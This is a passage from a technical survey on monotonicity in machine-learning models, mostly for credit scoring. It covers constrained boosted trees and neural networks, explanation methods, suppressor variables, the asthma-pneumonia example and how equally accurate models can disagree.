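| 71–75 | 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 | 0.269 |
| 76–80 | 0.768 − 1.094 | −0.326 |
| 81 and above | −1.094 | −1.094 |

During training, no step value can be negative, so a borrower who crosses a threshold upwards can lose points but not gain them, and the curve never rises. The team reversed the conditions for features that should increase the risk and dropped the rule for features without an expected direction.

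The 23 features form ten groups, called subscales, of one to four related features. One subscale, for example, covers how long the borrower has had credit. Within a subscale, the model adds up the points and applies the logistic function, which gives a probability of default based on those features alone. The final score is a weighted sum of the ten probabilities, and a second logistic function turns it into the predicted risk:

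r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀),

where σ is the logistic function and r₁ to r₁₀ are the subscale probabilities. The weights α cannot be negative either. A higher external risk estimate thus never raises the points, fewer points never raise the subscale's probability, and a lower probability never raises the final risk. This holds for every borrower, even though the features within a subscale interact. The logistic function is flatter near 0 and 1, so a late payment adds less to a delinquency subscale that is already close to 1.

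The team took the directions from FICO's list of requirements rather than learning them from the data. In Tan and colleagues' neural network, the time since the borrower last opened an account had an effect in the wrong direction. Here that feature belongs to the subscale on length of credit, where the rule on step values prevents such a reversal. The rule also makes the reasons given to applicants easier to use. For one high-risk case, the tool lists "AverageMInFile is 48 or less", meaning that the borrower's accounts are on average at most 48 months old. Because the curve runs in one direction, the borrower can tell that a longer history would not have raised the predicted risk.

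The guarantee does not cover missing values. The data have three codes for a missing external risk estimate, which receive 0, 0 and 1.094 points. All else equal, a borrower with an estimate of 60 would have a lower predicted risk if the estimate were missing.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, report the accuracy over ten splits of the data:

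| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| One-layer additive model with the same rules | 0.736 | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression on the steps, without the rules | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) on the steps | 0.732 | 0.800 |
| XGBoost on the original features | 0.709 | 0.782 |

The first four models are practically equal, since their AUCs vary by about 0.025 from split to split. This supports Rudin's premise about accuracy for a data set of about 10,000 borrowers with features that experts had prepared. Turning the features into steps raised XGBoost's AUC by 0.018, while the second layer raised the additive model's by only 0.001. An ordinary additive model would therefore have done just as well here, and its curves would have been easier to read.

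Most other entrants built a black-box model and then explained it. The organisers' judges saw partial explanations for only four cases and could not use the team's interactive tool, so they could not test whether any explanation was faithful. FICO ran its own evaluation and ranked the team's entry first.

### Curves that run the wrong way

An interpretable model may not be monotonic in every feature, as with the CORELS rules and age. An ensemble of a thousand constrained trees is monotonic, but it is not interpretable. The FICO challenge model has both properties because its developers built in each one separately. Still, an interpretable model lets its developers see that a feature's effect has the wrong direction before anyone relies on the model.

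In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) trained an EBM on the same 7,291 sites from the Christchurch earthquake that Kumar used for formal verification. Ground is more likely to slide sideways when groundwater is close to the surface, because more of the soil is saturated. The EBM's curve for groundwater depth mostly follows this rule, but it lowers the predicted risk at depths of less than 0.7 metres. A combined term also lowers the predicted risk where groundwater is shallow and shaking is strong.

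Hsiao and colleagues then looked at the data behind the dip. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had slid at two of them, compared with 42% of all sites. If the 21 sites were independent draws from the whole data set, two or fewer slides would occur only about once in 700 tries. Nearby sites are not independent, but the dip probably reflects something real about those places. Hsiao and colleagues suggest a factor missing from the model, such as soil type. If so, the model is right about the 21 sites but wrong about the effect of shallow groundwater elsewhere.

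Confidence intervals help a reader judge whether a bend like this would appear in new data. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives them for each curve, which previously required retraining the model many times. Even if a dip is pure noise, it makes the trained model non-monotonic and affects applicants' scores.

Because each curve is a table, developers can also correct it by hand. Hsiao and colleagues fitted monotonic curves to the parts they found physically plausible and used them to replace the parts that contradicted engineering knowledge. They made similar changes to the combined terms. The changes lowered accuracy by 4–5%. For sites with very shallow groundwater, the direction in the corrected earthquake model comes from the engineers, since the data there show the opposite. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable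 wind farm power control* (2026) takes a similar approach for turbines. It trains the most accurate EBM it can, then removes or adds terms on an expert's advice, even if that lowers accuracy.

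## Models constrained to be monotonic

Hsiao and colleagues could correct their earthquake model by hand because each of its curves is a table. An ensemble of a thousand trees or a neural network has no such tables to edit, so developers decide before training which features should have a monotonic effect and in which direction, and the training method produces a model that respects those constraints. The model can still be as nonlinear and as hard to inspect as any other black box.

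### Boosted trees

According to *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of XGBoost's documentation, the developer only has to enter 1 for each feature that should have an increasing effect, −1 for a decreasing effect and 0 for no constraint. LightGBM takes a similar list. The training algorithm then follows two extra rules.

A tree grows by splitting groups of cases. The algorithm tries many cut-offs on many features, gives each side of each split a value (roughly the average outcome of its cases), and keeps the split that reduces the error most. Under the first rule, the algorithm rejects any split on a constrained feature if the two sides' values are in the wrong order, as the Stack Overflow answer *how does xgboost enforce monotonicity constraints* explains.

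Suppose a model predicts the risk of default, and its prediction must increase with utilisation, the share of available credit that a borrower has drawn. The algorithm considers a split at 50% utilisation. Borrowers below it have an average risk of 0.3 and those above it 0.6, so the split is allowed. If the averages were reversed, the algorithm would reject this split and try others.

This rule alone does not make the tree monotonic. Suppose the algorithm next splits the low-utilisation group by the number of recent credit applications. A fifth of the group made many applications and have an average risk of 0.7, while the rest average 0.2. The rule allows this split because it isn't on utilisation. But a borrower with many applications now gets a risk of 0.7 at 40% utilisation and 0.6 at 60%, which is a violating pair. The developers of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning,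 warn in their test code that putting the values of two neighbouring nodes in order does not control the values of the nodes below them.

The second rule therefore limits every value below a split. The midpoint of 0.3 and 0.6 is 0.45, so later splits cannot produce a value above 0.45 in the low-utilisation group or below 0.45 in the high-utilisation group. The rule lowers the 0.7 to 0.45 to meet the first of these limits.

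These two rules are enough to ensure that the tree's output never falls as utilisation rises. Two inputs that differ only in utilisation follow the same path down the tree until a split on utilisation separates them. If no split does, they get the same value. If one does, the input with lower utilisation gets a value no higher than the midpoint, and the other gets a value no lower than the midpoint.

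A boosted model adds up many such trees, each multiplied by a small positive number. None of the trees falls as utilisation rises, so their sum cannot fall either. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, proves this for any non-negative weights. A rising tree with a negative weight would pull the sum down.

### Looser rules for trees

The midpoint rule guarantees the direction but is stricter than necessary. Suppose the algorithm had also split the high-utilisation group by applications, into 0.5 for few and 0.8 for many. A value of 0.7 for the low-utilisation borrowers with many applications would then satisfy the constraint, because otherwise identical high-utilisation borrowers get 0.8, but the midpoint rule would still cap it at 0.45.

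*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) compares two looser rules on an example with these values. The faster rule caps everything on the left at the lowest value now on the right, which is 0.5. The slower rule tracks which regions of the tree face each other. It caps the borrowers with many applications at 0.8, so they keep their true value of 0.7. With both rules, a new split in one branch can tighten the limits in another, so the algorithm must go back and update them. The slower rule can double the training time in extreme cases. LightGBM offers the faster and slower rules as its "intermediate" and "advanced" options respectively, according to *Monotonic Constraints in LightGBM*, a page on a personal website.

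*mBART* (2016), a Bayesian method that also adds up trees, uses a similar criterion. Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of inputs, and the method compares each box's value with those of the boxes bordering it. It draws each leaf value while holding the others fixed, so the constraint only limits the range of each draw.

CatBoost, the boosting software that *DISSOLVR* uses, instead enforces monotonicity after choosing a tree's splits. All the nodes at one level of the tree use the same split, so a tree with six levels of splits has 64 leaves. CatBoost adjusts the leaf values until every two leaves that differ only in a constrained feature have values in the right order. If one of the six splits is on utilisation, there are 32 such pairs.

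Constraints can also make a model capture less of a feature's effect than the developer hoped. According to the XGBoost documentation, the library's faster training methods consider only a limited number of cut-offs, and the constraint may rule out all of them, which produces needlessly shallow trees. Auguste and colleagues note that a split on a constrained feature near the top of the tree limits all the leaves below it, but the algorithm considers only the immediate gain. They therefore reduce the calculated gain of such splits by an amount that shrinks with depth. With their parameter set to 1, the algorithm avoids these splits at the top, counts half of their gain one level down, and counts three quarters at the next level.

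The constraint holds even if the data don't follow it. In XGBoost's example, the outcome depends on a feature x between 0 and 1 through 5x + sin(10πx), a rising line with waves on it. The slope is 5 + 10π cos(10πx), which is negative over about 45% of the range. An unconstrained model reproduces the waves, while a constrained one smooths them away and keeps the general rise. The constrained model's predictions therefore never fall when x alone increases, although the simulated outcome sometimes does.

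An algorithm's guarantee also depends on the code that implements it. Sharma and Wehrheim found pairs of inputs that violated monotonicity in LightGBM models. Scikit-learn's automatic tests check every node of a sample tree for the right order and the midpoint bound. For a finished model, Kumar's check of one tree at a time would be a safeguard that takes little computation. Scikit-learn does not allow the constraint in models with more than two classes.

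### Non-negative weights in neural networks

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function σ:

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

If σ never falls, as is true of most common activation functions, the slope of h in x₁ is either zero or has the same sign as w₁. If none of a network's weights are negative, its output therefore never falls when an input rises, because the same is true of each layer. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez keep every weight positive by using the exponential of a trained number as the weight. If a feature should lower the output, the developer feeds in its negative.

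Non-negative weights don't work well with ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, because they make the whole network convex, however many layers it has. A function is convex if its slope never decreases, and ReLU's slope is 0 and then 1. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one.

A ReLU network with non-negative weights computes a convex score, so it cannot represent a diminishing effect. In the logarithmic score from the first section, a raise of a given size adds fewer points the more someone already earns. The network must add at least as many points for the same raise at a higher income, so the closest it can come to the logarithmic curve is a straight line.

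Developers traditionally avoided this by using activations that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) reviews earlier proofs that four layers of such a network are enough to approximate any monotonic function when the activation is a step function. But a sigmoid is almost flat far from zero, so the training signal fades, and a network whose units all level off cannot continue a trend beyond the data.

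Sartor and colleagues prove that activations need to level off on only one side, provided that the side alternates from layer to layer. ReLU levels off on the left. Its mirror image, ReLU′(x) = −ReLU(−x), equals x below zero and stays at zero above it, so it levels off on the right. Combining them gives

ReLU(ReLU′(αx − 0.5) + 1),

which is 0 when αx is below −0.5, 1 when αx is above 0.5, and a straight ramp in between. As α grows, the ramp becomes a step, which no convex function can imitate.

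Their proof builds a four-layer network that, in the limit of very large weights, exactly fits any finite set of cases that respects monotonicity. With the cases ordered from lowest output to highest, the first layer draws a flat boundary between each pair. The next two layers combine these boundaries into one region per case, which contains that case and all later ones but none before it. Each region is assigned the increase in output from the previous case, and the last layer adds up the increases for the regions that contain the input. If three borrowers should get risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the increases are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The third borrower lies in all three regions and gets 0.6, while the first lies in only one and gets 0.1.

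To approximate a continuous monotonic function, one can take the cases from a fine grid. Both the function and the network rise between neighbouring grid points, so they stay close there. The design can therefore approximate any continuous monotonic function, but this does not guarantee that training will find a good approximation. The construction needs a unit for every pair of cases, or about 500,000 units for a thousand cases. The theorem is also limited to functions that are monotonic in all their inputs.

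The result has an odd consequence. If every weight is non-positive instead of non-negative, each layer reverses the direction, and an even number of layers restores it. For two consecutive layers with weights −a and −w, where a and w are non-negative,

−a × ReLU(−wx + b) = a × ReLU′(wx − b).

Two layers of non-positive weights with ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers of non-negative weights with ReLU's mirror image, −ReLU(−x), between them. A four-layer ReLU network with non-positive weights can therefore approximate any monotonic function, whereas one with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions.

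Such networks are still awkward to train, because bad initial weights can leave whole layers stuck at zero. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the weights take either sign and use the sign to choose the activation. A positive weight multiplies σ(x), and a negative one multiplies σ(−x). With ReLU, a weight of 2 gives 2 × ReLU(x), which rises for positive x, and a weight of −2 gives −2 × ReLU(−x), which rises for negative x. Neither function falls anywhere, so the network is monotonic whatever weights training produces. Standard initial weights worked without further tuning. It is still an open question whether activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU, also work.

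### Lattices and bounded slopes

Taking minimums also avoids the restriction to convex functions. A min-max network computes groups of linear formulas with non-negative coefficients, takes the largest value in each group, and then takes the smallest of those. Neither step can reverse the direction of an effect, and the minimum allows diminishing effects. For example, if i is income in thousands of dollars, min(2i, i + 50) rises by two points per thousand dollars up to $50,000 and by one point per thousand after that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such networks can approximate any monotonic function in theory but consider them weak in practice.

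A lattice is a table of values at the corners of a grid, with interpolation in between. It can reproduce the first section's score with an interaction, 2i − 5d + 0.05id, from four corners:

| | Debt 0 | Debt 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Income 0 | 0 | −500 |
| Income 200 | 400 | 900 |

The interpolated score increases with income exactly when the value rises with income in every column. Here it does, from 0 to 400 in the first column and from −500 to 900 in the second. The score is not monotonic in debt, because it falls with debt in the first row and rises in the second. A lender who wants the score to decrease with debt can require during training that the value in the lower right corner be at most 400. The interaction can remain, since debt may still affect rich and poor applicants differently.

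The table grows quickly with the number of features. With two grid points per feature, a lattice over 20 features has more than a million corners. Deep lattice networks therefore combine many small lattices, but Liu and colleagues report that these networks still need many parameters to perform well.

One can also start with a network g that isn't monotonic but whose slopes have a known limit. If the slope of g in income always lies between −λ and λ, then

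f = g + λ × income

has a slope between 0 and 2λ, so it is increasing in income. Conversely, any function with slopes between 0 and 2λ has this form. The developer adds such a term only for the features that need a direction. The difficulty is limiting the slopes without making the network too rigid, and Sartor and colleagues point out that one recent design of this type depends on very specific activation functions. If λ is too small, the model can't represent a steep but genuine effect.

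### Training until a check succeeds

Developers can also train an ordinary network and penalize violations of monotonicity, without changing the architecture. At each training step, Liu and colleagues draw 1,024 random points from the domain and add a penalty for every negative slope in a feature whose effect should be increasing. The penalty doesn't guarantee monotonicity, because the network may violate it between the sampled points, so they run the verification program described earlier after training. If the network fails, they increase the penalty and train again until it passes.

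Sivaraman and colleagues add the violating pairs that a solver finds to the training data. This makes violations rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so the researchers also change how the model predicts. One version returns the highest output that the network gives to any input with equal or lower values of the increasing features and the same values of the others. Raising one of these features only adds inputs to the comparison, so the highest output cannot fall. Every prediction therefore requires a search. In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) generated explanations for a small model of this kind that predicts fuel economy. Each case took 106 seconds on average, almost all of it spent running the model.

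### Comparing one feature with another

Constraints on single features do not ensure that a payment 90 days late counts at least as much as one 30 days late. That requires pairwise monotonicity, which the first section introduced. Chen and Ye distinguish a weak and a strong form. The weak form requires the more serious feature to matter at least as much as the other only when both start from the same value, while the strong form requires this from any starting values.

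Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, gives an example that calls for the weak form. An engineering school may value mathematics above verbal skill in applicants whose two test scores are equal, but an applicant with excellent mathematics and very poor verbal skills may gain more from improving their verbal skills. Late payments need the strong form, because a longer delay is always worse.

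Chen and Ye trained an additive model on a public credit data set with constraints for the weak form. It assigned these points of risk:

| Length of delay | No late payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The points increase along every row, and each step in a row is at least as large as the same step in the row above. But a borrower can still get a better score by paying later. For example, a borrower has had one delay of 60–89 days and one of 90 days or more, and has just missed another payment. If they pay after 30 days, their total is 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9 points. If they wait another month, it is 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4.

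More training would not fix this. In an additive model, the strong form requires the smallest step in the more serious row to be at least as large as the largest step in the less serious one. Here the smallest step is 0.3 and the largest is 0.8, so the model fails the requirement. If the curve for long delays flattens anywhere, the curve for shorter delays has to be flat everywhere, so shorter delays would not count. Chen and Ye conclude that features with diminishing effects need a joint term when the strong form applies. Their revised model has one term for all three counts, and it gives the borrower 3.1 points for paying after 30 days and 3.2 for waiting.

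With up to two delays of each kind, the joint term has 27 values, few enough for a reader to check one by one. Checking them matters because Chen and Ye enforce the rules with penalties at evenly spaced points and have no method to certify that the rules hold for continuous features.

A lender can also get the strong form from ordinary per-feature constraints by recoding the data. It counts delays of at least 30 days, at least 60 days and at least 90 days, rather than delays in separate ranges, and makes the model increasing in each count. When a delay grows from 45 to 75 days, the first count stays the same and the second goes up by one, so the predicted risk cannot fall. Each additional delay can still add less risk than the one before, and existing boosting software can enforce the constraints without modification.

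### Attributions whose signs hold

A monotonic model also makes some explanations more reliable. Baseline Shapley sets the features in a group J to the applicant's values x and all the others to the values b of its single reference input. When feature j joins the group, the output changes by

f(xⱼ, everything else) − f(bⱼ, everything else),

where "everything else" is identical in both terms. The two inputs therefore differ only in feature j. If the model is increasing in that feature, the change cannot be negative when xⱼ is above bⱼ, and it cannot be positive when xⱼ is below bⱼ. This is true of every group, and the attribution is an average of these changes with positive weights, so its sign can never contradict the model's direction.

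If a score increases with income and the reference income is 80, income cannot receive a positive attribution for an applicant who earns 50. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to such models, because it assumes a class of models that includes both increasing and decreasing ones.

Ordinary SHAP values, which compare a case with a whole data set, give a weaker guarantee. A feature above its average can get a negative attribution even when the model is increasing in that feature. For example, let the model be f(x) = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average output is 1/3. At x = 0.55, which is above the average of 0.5, the output is 0.30 and the attribution is −0.03. The attribution still never falls as x rises, but it changes sign at about 0.58, and with several features this point can depend on the values of the others.

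Chen shows that the sizes can mislead as well. The example is the risk score f = ln(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ counts delays of more than two months and x₂ counts shorter ones. The longer delays always matter more. For a borrower with four long delays and one short one, compared with a reference of none, the outputs that baseline Shapley uses are

f(4, 1) = 3.91, f(4, 0) = 3.71, f(0, 1) = 2.30 and f(0, 0) = 0.

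The attribution to long delays is ½ × (3.71 + 3.91 − 2.30) = 2.66, and to short delays ½ × (2.30 + 3.91 − 3.71) = 1.25. That is 0.67 per long delay and 1.25 per short one, so a borrower could conclude that short delays are almost twice as harmful as long ones. This happens because the first late payment has by far the largest effect, and the single short delay gets half the credit for being first, while the four long ones share the other half.

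Integrated Gradients gives 3.19 and 0.72, or 0.80 and 0.72 per payment, which is the right order. Chen proves that the order is always right when the model satisfies the strong form, because the method adds up the slopes of both features at the same points. Unlike baseline Shapley, however, Integrated Gradients can lower a feature's attribution when the feature's value rises, even if the model is increasing in that feature. For example, with the function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) and x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75, but the attribution to x₁ drops from 0.25 to 0.19.

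Chen also tested an ordinary neural network, trained on the credit data without a constraint. One more delay of 30–59 days lowered a borrower's predicted risk by 0.015. Both methods still gave these delays a positive attribution, and the baseline Shapley value rose with the extra delay. Attributions match the direction of a feature's effect when the model is monotonic, but attributions that match expectations do not show that the model is monotonic.

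### Exact explanations with few model runs

Marques-Silva and colleagues use monotonicity to find a different type of explanation, a minimal set of features that determines the decision. If these features keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. This no longer holds if any feature is removed from the set.

Their example is a grading formula. The final mark is 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional project if that is higher, and 9 points earn an A. A student has 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and no project, which makes 9.5. The method tests one feature at a time by setting it to its lowest and then its highest possible value:

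- With a quiz mark of 0, the total drops to 6.5 and the grade to C, so the quiz stays in the explanation.
- With an exam mark of 0, the total is 3.5 and the grade is E, so the exam stays too.
- The homework mark can go from 0 to 10 and the grade remains an A. The same goes for the project.

The explanation is that scores of 10 in the quiz and 10 in the exam guarantee an A. Two runs per feature are enough because the model is monotonic. If a feature's lowest and highest values give the same grade, every value between them must too. In an unconstrained model, the grade could still differ for values in between.

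The time needed to find one explanation thus grows only in proportion to the number of features. Finding every such explanation is harder. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a model has more than a certain number of them is NP-complete, though in their experiments a logic solver listed them all with little extra computation. They also tested Anchor, a widely used heuristic that produces similar rules. Anchor's rule had exceptions in 64% of 39 bankruptcy-risk cases and 19% of 69 cases from a medical data set. Anchor needed about 1,200 runs of the model per case on the bankruptcy data and 3,000 on the medical data, compared with 24 and 16 for the exact method.

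In lending, monotonicity extends these explanations beyond the exact values they state. Suppose an income of 60 and a debt of 10 guarantee approval. If the model is increasing in income and decreasing in debt, any income of at least 60 with a debt of at most 10 also guarantees approval. The explanation therefore covers a whole region, like the ones Günther and colleagues want on their explanation cards, without a search for its boundaries.

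The method requires the model to be monotonic in every feature. If a lender has constrained only some features, it can hold the unconstrained ones at the applicant's values and test the constrained ones. The resulting guarantee is still valid but may include features that don't matter.

### Guaranteed but not readable

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that monotonicity lets people reason about one feature independently of the others. This holds for the direction of a feature's effect, but the size can still depend on the other features. Suppose a risk score is the product of utilisation and a measure of past arrears, both between 0 and 1, so that the score never falls when either rises. Reducing utilisation doesn't change the score of a borrower without past arrears, but it lowers the score one for one for a borrower with the maximum arrears measure.

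Even without an interaction, the constraint doesn't determine the shape of the relationship. One constrained model might add 100 points all at once when income reaches 50, while another might add them evenly between 0 and 100. An applicant whose income rose from 49 to 50 would gain 100 points under the first model and one point under the second. A model that ignores income also satisfies the constraint. The applicant can be sure that a higher income won't lower their score, but someone has to run the model on their record to learn whether it would raise it.

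Most features may also have no constraint. In the data sets that Sartor and colleagues use, 4 of 13 features are constrained for predicting reoffending, 5 of 28 for loan defaults and 8 of 280 for the popularity of blog posts. For the rest, a user still has to rely on the plots, attributions and searches described in the earlier sections.

An unconstrained feature can undo the effect of a constrained one. If a lender constrains its score to increase with income but leaves the ratio of debt to income unconstrained, a raise changes both features and may lower the score. If the score must also decrease as the ratio increases, a raise cannot lower the score, because it increases income and reduces the ratio.

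## Direction in the model and direction in the outcome

A lender can constrain its model so that a higher income never raises the predicted risk, and still not know whether people with higher incomes default less often. The sentence "higher income means lower risk" can stand for three different claims:

- The predicted risk falls when income rises and every other feature stays fixed. This is a direction in the model.
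- People in the data with higher incomes default less often. This is a direction in the data.
- If someone's income went up, that person would become less likely to default. This is a causal direction.

A reader can find the direction in the model from a coefficient or a curve, and a solver can prove it for some black boxes, but neither method establishes the direction in the data or the causal direction. The direction in the model is how predictions differ between people who are alike in every recorded feature but one. The direction in the data is how outcomes differ between groups that may differ in many other ways, and the causal direction is how the outcome changes for the same person when the feature changes.

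### A weight without a relationship

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show that a feature can have a direction in the model but none in the outcome, even in a linear model with two features. The outcome z is either −1 or 1. The first feature is the outcome plus a disturbance η, so x₁ = z + η. The second feature is the disturbance alone, so x₂ = η, which is independent of the outcome. Because x₁ − x₂ = z, a linear model with weights 1 and −1 predicts the outcome perfectly. A reader who sees the weight of −1 can correctly conclude that the model's output falls as x₂ rises with x₁ held fixed, but would be wrong to conclude that z = 1 is less common at high values of x₂.

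Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for it. If, in made-up numbers, normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age and the risk depends only on the excess, the model's score is pressure − 0.5 × age − 100. At a reading of 130, a 30-year-old scores 15 and a 70-year-old scores −5. The negative weight on age is right for people with the same reading, but it doesn't mean that old age protects against the disease, since old and young people get it equally often.

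In the more general version that Wilming and colleagues analyse, both features contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. In the best linear model, the suppressor's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's weight, so its sign depends only on how the noise in the two features is correlated. Its size can also mislead. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the only feature related to the outcome.

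Wilming and colleagues then derived the results of common explanation methods for this model. Partial dependence and the usual form of SHAP reproduce the suppressor's weight exactly. Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, also give it non-zero values. Permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows after shuffling a feature, rates it as important. The nearest counterfactual changes both features, so a person following it would alter something that has no bearing on the outcome.

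A few methods give the suppressor exactly zero, including the marginal plot, which averages the predictions for real cases at each value of a feature, and the covariance between the feature and the model's output. Both use the correlations among the features, so the effect of x₂ and the matching change in x₁ cancel. The marginal plot describes the data, whereas partial dependence describes the model. Wilming and colleagues judge every method by whether it singles out features related to the outcome, so some of the failures they report are accurate descriptions of the model.

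Using a readable model does not prevent this error, since the misleading number is the model's own coefficient. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, find the same problem in additive models and extend the covariance method to them, which greatly improved attributions on a benchmark of synthetic images. The problem also affects audits for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may put weight on sex or race to remove that attribute's influence from another feature. In the example above, the weight on x₂ makes the output x₁ − x₂ unrelated to x₂, and deleting x₂ from the model would bring the dependence back.

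According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), how often this happens in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. Real suppressors are also unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome.

### Asthma and pneumonia

With a suppressor, the direction in the model differs from the direction in the data. Even when the two match, acting on them can be dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. A rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight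 to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that their risk of death fell below that of the general population.

The project was meant to decide who needed admission. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive. Testing the model on held-out patients would not have exposed the fault, because the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care.

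Logistic regression learned the same pattern, and so did the additive model with pairwise terms that Caruana and colleagues later trained on data from the project. In both models, people could see the pattern and change it. In the logistic regression, the researchers only had to replace the negative weight with zero or a positive number. They rejected the more accurate neural networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before editing the model.

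A monotonicity constraint would have fixed only half of the problem. If the developer forbids asthma from lowering the predicted risk, the best-fitting constrained model sets the effect of asthma to zero, because the effect in the data is negative. The model then treats asthmatics like anyone else. Few asthmatics in the data went without intensive care, so doctors have to estimate the extra risk they would face at home.

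Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### What stays fixed when features are linked

A computer can easily change one feature and keep the rest fixed, but the result may not correspond to any change in a person's life. Suppose a lender's risk score is

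0.02 × income + 4 × (debt ÷ income),

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The coefficient of income is positive, so it looks as if earning more makes a borrower riskier. But the coefficient compares people with the same ratio, so the one who earns more also owes proportionally more.

An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 has a score of 2.60. If their income rises to 60 and their debt stays the same, their debt-to-income ratio drops from 0.40 to 0.33 and their score falls to 2.53. For an applicant with a debt of 5, the same raise increases the score from 1.40 to 1.53. The model is monotonic in each of its two inputs, income and the debt-to-income ratio, but a raise changes both, so it can increase or decrease the score.

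Retraining without the ratio might well turn the coefficient of income negative, because income would then also be a proxy for the burden of debt. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features changes the curves of the features correlated with them.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a credit model that uses income, the loan amount and the loan as a share of income. For each feature, the paper counts how often the attribution has its more common sign. The figure is 79% for the loan's share of income, 59% for the loan amount and 53% for income. The signs for income are almost evenly split, even though the output is most sensitive to income. The paper attributes some of this inconsistency to a real interaction, in which income raises the risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise.

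The 53% figure is weaker evidence of an unstable direction than it seems. If the attributions compare each applicant with an average, as SHAP values do, their sign flips at the average income even in a linear model, so a linear model could produce the same figure. The paper is still right that a sentence such as "the applicant's income increased their risk" describes one case and cannot be generalised.

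Knowing which features move together is also not enough to advise someone on what to change. A higher income, for example, may affect debt by making it easier to pay off. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that such advice generally requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another, which nobody can get from observational data alone.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

When features are strongly linked, the data may not even determine the direction in the model. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, the formulas

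2x₁, 3x₁ − x₂ and 3x₂ − x₁

give identical predictions for every case. The output rises with x₁ in the first two and falls in the last. Zhang and colleagues describe the general version for additive models. If a function of one feature can be approximated by functions of the others, a developer can add any multiple of it to that feature's curve, subtract the same amount from the other curves, and get almost the same predictions.

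Features need not be identical for this to matter. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) describes the set of linear models that fit nearly as well as the best one. Their coefficients fill an ellipsoid around the best-fitting values, and the ellipsoid is long and thin when features correlate. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, consider all the models whose mean squared error is at most ε above the minimum. Each coefficient can then differ from its best value by up to

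√(ε / (1 − ρ²)).

Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 and ε is 0.01. If the features are uncorrelated, a coefficient can vary by 0.1 either way. With a correlation of 0.95, it can vary by 0.32. A best-fitting coefficient of 0.3 would then be negative in some models that predict almost as well. The paper's remedy is to keep only the statements that hold in all the good models.

Experiments on real data confirm that accurate models differ internally, though they measure attributions or their ranks, not directions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models for each of 81 data sets. In one data set, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another with nearly identical accuracy. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that predict equally well, across 24 data sets, and found that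 their explanations disagreed mainly because the models were of different types. The explanation a loan applicant receives can therefore depend on whether the lender chose a linear model or a tree ensemble.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes that averaging many good models may not solve the problem, because many different ensembles may fit equally well too. Zhang and colleagues think how much this matters depends on the purpose. A lender that wants predictable automatic decisions can settle on one model, but a researcher who wants insight into the data shouldn't rely on a single set of features.

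### Imposing a direction

A lender could choose, from several equally accurate models, the one whose directions match its expectations. The directions would then come from the lender, because the data did not determine them. Similarly, a model constrained to increase in a feature will increase or stay flat whatever the data contain, so the fitted model is no evidence for the assumed direction.

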